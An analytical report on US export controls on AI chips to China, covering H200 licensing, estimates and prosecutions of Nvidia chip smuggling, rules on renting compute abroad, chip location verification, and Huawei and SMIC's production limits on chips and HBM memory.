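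The Chinese government worried, with good reason, about depending on the United States. In 2025 Washington had restricted sales of the H20, then allowed them again three months later as part of a trade deal. If a company had planned its services around the H200, its supply would have depended on the next round of talks. Nvidia's own halt came about three months after the first large deliveries.

Beijing allowed some purchases, and its main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, decided on each one separately. In July officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, according to a report by The Information cited by AsiaOne. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

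This division makes sense as industrial policy. Chinese developers would lose the most by using weaker chips for training, while inference is easier to spread over many slower chips. Inference also brings domestic chipmakers steady orders that grow with the number of users, giving them money and a chance to find and fix faults.

Developers generally program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools the company has built up since 2007, and have to rework their code to run it well on another maker's processors. Once they have done so, they have less reason to return to Nvidia. Large sales of H200s would have let Chinese companies put off reworking their code.

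Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese regulators wanted buyers to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, which could not supply enough power to run them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 would need up to 420 megawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment. The policy therefore left most of the chips idle, while Chinese companies paid three times the earlier price for the few on the mainland. Beijing accepted this in the hope of becoming less dependent on American suppliers.

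Beijing may not have reduced that dependence as much as it hoped. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with American export rules. At list price the order would cost over $35 billion, almost fifteen times Nvidia's licensed sales to China that quarter. The cards may not all be delivered, and Beijing could hold them back too.

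### Do sales keep China on American technology?

Huang argues that without access to American chips, Chinese developers would turn to Huawei, giving it a protected home market in which to grow, improve its products and set technical standards. He told the House committees that America must not repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G", the generation of mobile networks in which Huawei became a leading supplier. In April he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kessler gave a similar reason for the January rule in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

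The first part of Huang's argument holds up well. After four years of controls and repeated encouragement to buy Chinese chips, China's largest internet companies still ordered millions of Nvidia's weaker chips.

The H200 episode counts against the claim that an American ban gives Huawei a protected market. Washington lifted its ban on the H200 for approved buyers, but Beijing protected the market anyway, especially for inference. Chinese officials as well as American ones now decide how much of that market Nvidia can have. Tom's Hardware reported that Huang told investors Nvidia's share had fallen from 95 percent to zero, and the American licences did little to restore it.

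Huang could reply that the controls made Beijing so determined. He argued in May 2025 that they had already strengthened Chinese competitors, and the H200 decision came more than three years after the first restrictions. Loosening the controls once in 2026 can't show what China would have done if the United States had never restricted chips. But China was already trying to build its own chip industry before October 2022, and it had seen Huawei lose access to TSMC in 2020. The controls probably added urgency to an ambition it already had.

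Even so, Huang's reply weakens the case for this kind of sale. If fear of being cut off drives Beijing's policy, then selling China a chip one generation behind, under licences that an American president can withdraw, will do little to change that policy. An offer would have to be hard to reverse to have a chance of changing it, and neither Congress nor the administration has proposed such an offer.

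### What the chips would have added

Opponents of sales argue that Chinese laboratories mainly lack computing power. They say China has plenty of skilled researchers, and each H200 eases a shortage that those researchers would otherwise have to work around. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the United States "should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China".

The street prices support the claim that chips are scarce, and so does Beijing's decision to make an exception for training. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors but evidently accepted that these were not yet good enough for training.

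The table shows how long different quantities of H200s would take to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, assuming, as before, that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| H200s | What the number refers to | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Delivered to each of several companies | 290 days |
| 100,000 | Most that American licences reportedly allowed one company | 29 days |
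| 200,000 | Upper limit of China's reported approvals, all companies together | 14 days |
| 600,000 | Reported stock in Hong Kong | 5 days |

No company would have had the whole Hong Kong stock, and chips lose some efficiency as a cluster grows. But the first two rows show the difference between attempting one large model in most of a year and attempting about one a month. For the companies that bought H200s, Beijing's import policy limited legal supply more than Washington's export policy did.

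Because few H200s were delivered, it is hard to use the episode as evidence that selling them was safe. Chinese laboratories did not leap ahead because of the sales, but they received only a fraction of the chips the United States had been willing to allow. It also remains unclear whether the January rule's safeguards would work with hundreds of thousands of chips in use.

The two sides also disagree about whether imported chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. If Huawei could easily make more processors, each H200 sold might take an order from it, as Sacks and Huang have argued. If Huawei already sells all it can produce, as limits on its manufacturing suggest, each H200 adds to China's total. High prices for scarce chips suggest that imports are adding to the total, at least for now. Beijing seems to have been thinking ahead to a time when Huawei can make enough chips and will need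 customers for them.

### What the controls cost American companies

Nvidia's accounts give little support at present to another argument for the sales, that revenue from China pays for American research. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October, about twice as much as a year earlier, and licensed sales to China made up $2.4 billion of it, or 2 percent. Net income was $65.3 billion. Operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion. The company returned three times that amount, $28.1 billion, to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, so it does not need the revenue from China to pay for its research.

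The potential market is larger. In May 2025 Huang estimated China's AI market at $50 billion. That would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate, though the market has probably grown since, and Nvidia would not win all of it.

Nvidia's losses have been clearest when Washington or Beijing changed policy suddenly. When the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. The company also reported that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. In the first half of its 2027 financial year, which ended in July 2026, it took another $0.4 billion charge on H200s. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s that its American licences covered.

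Nvidia's lost sales in China overstate the harm to the company while chips are in short supply. If memory, packaging and foundry capacity limit how many accelerators Nvidia can make, it can use the supplies and capacity not needed for China to make chips it can sell elsewhere. The company loses more when it has already made the chips and has no other buyer, or when demand falls and factories have spare capacity.

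Other American suppliers may have fewer alternatives. The best-known estimate of their losses comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three co-authors. It found that when American companies' Chinese customers came under export controls, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of about 2.5 percent relative to what the wider market would predict. That reduced the market value of a typical supplier by $857 million, and of all the suppliers together by $130 billion.

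Crosignani and his co-authors also found that the affected companies borrowed less from banks, earned lower profits and employed fewer people. These companies became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some the controls did not cover, and the study found no evidence that new customers at home or in friendly countries replaced them.

The $130 billion is a one-time fall in the companies' market value, so it can't be compared directly with annual sales. It also reflects controls on particular Chinese customers, not the present limits on chip performance, and it predates most of the boom in AI spending. Nvidia has since grown enormously with little Chinese revenue, but its growth isn't evidence of how a smaller supplier fared if it lost a major customer and had no such boom to make up for it.

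## How do Chinese companies still get the use of restricted chips?

Chinese companies had other ways to get powerful chips while Washington and Beijing argued over the H200. Smugglers brought restricted Nvidia chips into China. Chinese companies also used such chips abroad, by buying them through foreign subsidiaries or renting computing power from data centres owned by others. Smuggling was always illegal, but the other two routes were generally legal until the United States restricted them.

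| Route | When a licence became necessary |
|---|---|
| Shipping chips to China | 2022 for the A100 and H100, late 2023 for the A800 and H800, April 2025 for the H20 |
| Selling chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | 17 November 2023, though the position was unclear between May 2025 and May 2026 |
| Supplying chips to a data centre abroad that rents computing power to Chinese companies | 19 November 2026, above a set amount of computing power |

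### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Researchers can't count smuggled chips directly, so they estimate the number from court cases, press investigations and the number of sellers in China. CNAS (2023) forecast that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. That forecast soon looked too low. In written testimony to a House committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen said industry sources had told him of large H100 smuggling operations by early 2024. Journalists at The Information later interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, and each network provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

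CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. By its middle estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the training capacity and 6 percent of the inference capacity that China acquired that year.

The most detailed estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, or about a third of China's AI computing power. Its 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers reached the figure in two ways:

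- They added up public allegations about diverted or missing chips, which came to the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s. They reduced this for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it on the assumption that investigators had detected about a quarter of the trade. This gave 530,000.
- They multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold, a method borrowed from CNAS, and added an allowance for chips that bypassed those sellers. This gave 700,000.

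The second method shows why the ranges are so wide. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying these figures gives a total of anywhere from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million.

The next table counts actual chips, with 90 percent ranges in brackets. It includes an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology.

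| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used several of the same assumptions. Epoch AI also based its detection rate partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for 89 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations, and no court has ruled on either.

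Still, smuggling on this scale would matter more than the legal H200 trade has so far. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is well above the 200,000 H200s that Beijing was reportedly prepared to let in.

### The main prosecutions

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who had worked for Super Micro, and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. According to the prosecutors, an intermediary company hid the Chinese customers, and the men set up dummy servers to satisfy inspectors after the real ones had gone. Epoch AI noted that the indictment specifically alleged $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025.

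The Department of Justice announced a new version of the indictment on 8 December, adding Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive (*Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). One of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP (*US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). Shao faces charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the government, which carry a combined maximum of 30 years in prison (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026).

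Sun pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to violate export laws. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Super Micro says it is cooperating and that the defendants broke its policies.

Other known cases are far smaller. A plea deal with a company called Hao Global covered 1,776 H100s that investigators believe reached China. Epoch AI also lists alleged diversions of about 1,600 H100s by ALX Solutions and 400 A100s in a case involving Janford Realtor. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so American prosecutors mostly have to pursue the people who move them out of other countries. Those people may be out of reach by the time they are charged, and convicting them doesn't recover the chips.

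### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, grew in three years from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business into one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to a CNN investigation summarised in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026).

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 is one reason for the suspicion that chips went to China, but it doesn't prove that they did. Some could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit.

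Some reports give larger figures. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cited reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* refers to 240,000 banned chips moved into China. The earlier reports gave 136,000 GPUs, so the two counts can't both describe Megaspeed's whole trade.

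The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, and the Justice Department later took over with a criminal investigation, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. In February 2025, Singapore opened its own inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases.

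Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia over six months had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). In November 2026, Nvidia said the claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked".

The December indictment contradicts that account. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China, including to a conglomerate with military ties. They also allege that Super Micro put a hold on Megaspeed in February 2025 and that Liaw bypassed it by having a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers. A court has yet to test these claims.

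### The Senate hearing

The case drew more attention because Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, who is not related to him. The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing. China's embassy called the allegations groundless. The December indictment does not name her or accuse her of wrongdoing, according to Inquisitr.

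In his opening statement to two House committees on 1 December, Jensen Huang said that as far as he knew, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". In what he wrote for the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he said only that he "did not believe" it was doing so, and promised to find out. Hanson (2026) pointed out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that the second statement could remain true even if investigators proved diversion.

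At the Senate hearing, Huang said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first acknowledgement of the smuggling. Three days later, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

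Much now depends on what Nvidia knew. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company. Export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so an early, specific warning about Megaspeed would weaken Nvidia's defence for any later sales. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

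### Chips bought by subsidiaries abroad

The first chip rule, from October 2022, restricted sales mainly by the chip's destination. A Chinese company could therefore buy A100s for a subsidiary in Singapore, as long as neither company was on a blacklist and the chips stayed out of restricted countries. The headquarters test closed this route in November 2023.

On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in guidance that the test still applied, although the administration had said a year earlier that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained the test.

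The dispute is about whether the requirement applied during the year in between. BIS treats the guidance as a statement of existing law, and in its November rule it describes the requirement as already in effect. But an exporter could reasonably have understood the May 2025 announcement to cover the whole Diffusion Rule, including the headquarters test. Morrison Foerster says there was "a lack of clarity" about which of the older requirements in that rule remained valid.

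BIS has the stronger argument on the text, because a promise not to enforce a rule doesn't repeal it, and BIS did not formally remove the Diffusion Rule until November 2026. But fairness favours the exporters, who could point to the government's own announcement if officials penalised sales from that year.

### Renting chips in someone else's data centre

A company in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia by sending its data and instructions over the internet. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Renting chips this way was therefore generally legal for years, though sellers had to avoid blacklisted customers and prohibited uses. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates exclude rented chips.

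The rule of 19 November 2026 controls chips according to how a data centre uses them, but does not declare remote computing to be an export. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. If a data centre already has the chips and later crosses that threshold, the party responsible for the change needs a licence. Officials review applications case by case.

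For the H100 and H200, which both have a TPP of 15,832, the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

For Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

That is fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-GPU cabinets. If a Malaysian data centre owned 2,000 H100s and rented 500 of them to a Beijing company, it would be providing about 7.9 million TPP, so it would not need a licence under this part of the rule. If it rented the company 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP, it would need one.

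The limit is low for a rule aimed at frontier models. At the speed assumed earlier, a cluster at the limit, 758 H100s, would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have been almost three times the limit. But the sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory wanted in 2025 are only about 2 percent of the limit, so the rule does little about small military jobs.

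Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing work among connected sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share resources and balance work as a single system. Sites that don't operate this way each have their own threshold. This leaves more room for inference than for training, since the chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how sites are added up to be important subjects in the industry's comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

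Data centres that already provided this much computing power have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they may face export restrictions. Morrison Foerster also says BIS makes "contestable" claims in the rule about whether some earlier arrangements were legal, so companies may still disagree over past business.

The export controls exempt commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online service shows its users. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that these systems do not pose the same security threat. But the chips that run a recommender system can also train a language model. Companies such as ByteDance have a use for both, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which one the chips are being used for.

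The rule's new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil lets officials examine a buyer like Megaspeed before the chips leave. It also makes ordinary companies in those countries wait for permission. American-owned companies there are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

For the United States, rental has an advantage over the other routes because the chips stay outside China. The data centre can cut off a customer within minutes if officials object, whereas nobody can recall a chip that has reached Shenzhen. This is an argument for licensing some rentals instead of refusing them all. However, a customer can train a model and download the weights before anyone objects.

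### Can anyone check where the chips are?

Sellers make the first check by looking into who owns a customer and whether its orders make sense. This costs the government little, but the seller doing the checking also profits from the sale. If the indictment is accurate, Super Micro's compliance staff identified Megaspeed as a problem and a colleague bypassed them. The new rule also requires data centres to investigate indirect Chinese ownership, which will be hard where investors hold their shares through several countries.

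Inspectors can catch what paperwork doesn't show, but only if they test the equipment. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers and 100 of them are dummies. An inspector who picks 30 at random and makes each one run a calculation has only about a 4 percent chance of missing every dummy (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). An inspector who only counts cabinets may miss them all. Testing even a small random sample is therefore effective, but it requires funding for trained staff, the host country's consent and repeat visits, since servers can be removed after an inspection.

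Location verification would check the chips continuously. In one version, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in China. Congestion can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer, because the signal can't travel faster than light.

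The Chip Security Act in the House defence bill could lead to wide use of location checks. The main objections concern cost, privacy and reliability. Somebody would have to run trusted servers near the world's data centres and update the software on chips already in use. Some customers keep their computers off the internet for security and would have to open a connection. Foreign buyers may also suspect that a chip that reports its location could report other things, and Chinese regulators have already accused Nvidia of security flaws in the H20.

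The privacy objection is manageable if the system measures only distance, because the server doesn't need the customer's data or the exact address. Reliability is the harder problem. A chip that stops responding may be in China, but it may also be broken or switched off. A smuggler who extracted its secret key could use another device to respond in the chip's place, so the method depends on how well the manufacturer protects the key.

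Even an imperfect system of location checks would help against bulk smuggling. A few broken chips are normal, but if 50,000 chips at one company stopped reporting their location, investigators would have a reason to visit within days. Location checks would not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power, since the rented chips are where they are supposed to be.

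## How far can China make AI chips of its own?

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Together, these chips will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of the chips Nvidia ships this year. Huawei now relies mainly on SMIC to make its processors, and the United States restricts the machines SMIC can buy and the memory that goes beside the processors.

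### Machines, parts and people

The restrictions in the October 2022 rule depend largely on what a Chinese fab makes. An exporter that knows a fab makes logic chips at about 16 nm or below, or the more advanced kinds of memory, needs a licence to supply that production with anything under American jurisdiction, including ordinary spare parts. Some specialised machines need a licence for any fab in China. The rule also covers parts for Chinese companies that build chipmaking machines.

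A US citizen, permanent resident or company needs a licence to deliver or service equipment for an advanced Chinese fab, even when no American product is involved. American toolmakers immediately had to withdraw engineers who were working inside Chinese fabs. In 2023 BIS exempted most Americans who work for companies, such as ASML, that are based in certain allied countries.

No Chinese chipmaker has an EUV machine. SMIC ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government never allowed ASML to deliver it. China can still buy some immersion DUV machines, which raise the numerical aperture to 1.35 by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer. It cannot buy the best ones, which print no finer than the older models but work faster and align each pattern more accurately with the one below it. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) noted in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the research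 firm SemiAnalysis, that ASML could still ship its older NXT:1980 to China, even to some SMIC sites, and that the machine could make 7 nm-class chips.

A rule based on what a fab makes is hard to enforce when the same machine can produce both 28 nm and 7 nm chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that companies on the Entity List built bridges to neighbouring buildings that were not listed and could still receive advanced equipment.

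BIS set its December 2024 limit on HBM low enough to cover every kind then in production. The foreign direct product rule extends the restriction to Samsung and SK Hynix, which make most of the world's HBM. BIS announced the restriction on 2 December and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of HBM in those few weeks, out of 11.4 million in all. Chinese buyers also had months to prepare, because news of the plan leaked in July.

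### How SMIC manages without EUV

An immersion DUV machine can print features as small as 38 nm, so the closest lines it can print in a single exposure repeat about every 76 nm (one line and one gap). The finest wires on a 7 nm-class chip are closer together, repeating about every 40 nm.

Engineers can print every other line, etch those lines into the wafer, then print the rest with a second mask. The two patterns have to line up almost perfectly. If the lines and gaps are each 20 nm wide and the second pattern lands 5 nm off, the gaps will alternate between 15 and 25 nm, and current may leak across the narrow ones.

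Another method starts with coarse lines. Engineers coat the sides of each line with a thin film and then dissolve the line, leaving two fine lines in its place. Repeating the process leaves four. This reduces the alignment problem but takes more rounds of depositing and etching, so SMIC depends on foreign deposition and etching machines as well as lithography machines.

The extra steps take time. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, while similar work at TSMC takes about three. Engineers also learn more slowly because they have to wait months to find out whether a change has reduced the number of faulty chips.

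Each step can also add defects, and large dies are more likely to contain one. If defects land at random:

share of working dies = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of Huawei's phone chips work. Since each chip measures 137 square millimetres, that yield implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, only 12 percent of chips measuring 800 square millimetres, about the size of the H100, would work.

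The table applies the formula to Huawei's last two AI chips on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. It uses 0.26 defects per square centimetre for a less mature process and 0.10 for a more mature one. Both defect rates are illustrative because SMIC keeps its yields secret.

| Die | Dies per wafer | Working dies at 0.26 | Working dies at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, about 665 mm² | 80 | 14 | 41 |
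| Ascend 950, about 400 mm² | 143 | 51 | 96 |

Both processors use two dies, so at the higher defect rate, one wafer provides enough working dies for seven 910Cs or 25 of the 950s. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller. A designer can save some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part, so the real difference may be smaller.

### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

The smaller dies reduce performance. The Ascend 950 does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. That is more than three times the H20's, but about half that of the H200 or the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. With 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950.

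By its specifications, the 950 is even weaker than its predecessor, the 910C. Judging by its production totals, Epoch AI counts a 910C as about 0.8 of an H100. The 910C contained two-thirds more silicon than the 950, and TSMC had made many of its dies. As Huawei moves to dies from SMIC, it has had to accept less processing power in each chip.

SMIC makes the 950's dies on its N+3 process, which fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The process TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

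Huawei plans to launch its next chip, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than it first planned, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If the chip doubles the 950's performance, as Huawei promises, it will roughly match the H100. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* had forecast that no Chinese chip would do so before late 2027. But Rubin does 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, almost nine times as many as the 960DT would even with that doubling.

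Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 GPUs in one rack. Customers have installed more than 1,000 of Huawei's 910C systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

In July 2026 Huawei showed a 1,024-chip version of its newer Atlas 950 system, rated at 2 exaflops (billion billion operations a second) with 4-bit numbers. A rack of 72 Nvidia B300s reaches about 0.97 exaflops, so Huawei's system has about twice the computing power but uses 14 times as many chips. The full version will connect 8,192 chips.

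These totals make the larger system look better than it is. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 GPUs can send data to one another at full speed at the same time, but in the full Atlas 950, data moving between distant chips must pass through shared connections, which can become congested. Huawei hasn't published figures showing how much this slows the system. Epoch AI considers big systems the area where Huawei competes best. However, these systems need skilful programming to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

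Huawei's chip output is less uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the company produced 800,000 in 2025. The market researcher IDC counted 812,000 shipped, according to *华为“韬定律”新进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. IDC gave Chinese companies 41 percent of the roughly 4 million AI cards shipped in China that year and Nvidia 55 percent. Cards differ so much in performance that these shares are a poor measure of computing capacity.

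### Memory is the tightest limit

Much of Huawei's past output depended on foreign parts, including the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had also acquired 13 million foreign HBM stacks by 2025. A 910C uses eight stacks, so these would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile this year.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how much Huawei still lacks Chinese HBM.

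| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Only 16 percent of these chips use Chinese HBM. About a third use foreign HBM, and the rest use none. The 950PR has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. Huawei sells the 950PR for processing users' prompts, which takes less bandwidth than generating the answers.

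SMIC's wafers look less scarce than memory. At the yields in the example above, making every die for these 1.5 million chips would take about 8,600 wafers a month, or about 10,800 if one finished package in five failed. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, so even the higher figure would be about 18 percent of its capacity. Phone chips and AI chips from other designers, such as Cambricon, compete for the same production lines, but SMIC could give Huawei more wafers if Huawei had enough memory to use them. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026.

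Prices also suggest that memory is scarce. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM. A broker in Shenzhen said that a stack of a recent type, HBM3E, cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The 950DT needs four stacks, which would cost about $16,000 at that price. Epoch AI assumes that the whole chip sells for about $20,000. By September, Chinese companies had raised the prices of new AI chips by as much as 50 percent as memory became more expensive, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). Memory is short worldwide, so the controls don't explain all of the increase.

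Beijing's own requests support the same conclusion. Patel and colleagues noted that in the 2025 trade talks, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

China's best hope of ending the shortage is CXMT, its largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM. To turn DRAM into HBM, a company has to thin the chips, etch thousands of vertical holes through them, fill the holes with metal and bond the chips into a stack. One bad layer can ruin the stack. CXMT expected to be added to the Entity List, so it bought years' worth of tools in 2024, but it had not been added by September 2025.

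SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether CXMT is on schedule. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its HBM. If that is right, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high.

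Huawei also plans to present an HBM design with twice as many data connections per unit area as the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). But the design does not solve the problem of making millions of stacks.

Even if CXMT keeps to the schedule, Huawei will remain far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and that it will have 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei's output in 2030 would reach 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is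 likely to make in 2028.

### China's own lithography machines

SMIC can't catch up with TSMC's processes unless China builds an EUV machine or finds another way to pack transistors together. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a light source for EUV machines that it said used 90 percent Chinese components. The source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). Commercial machines use 250 watts or more, so with the same optics and photoresist, a 15-watt source would take at least 16 times as long to expose each wafer. A complete machine also needs extremely smooth mirrors and a stage that positions the wafer with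 nanometre accuracy.

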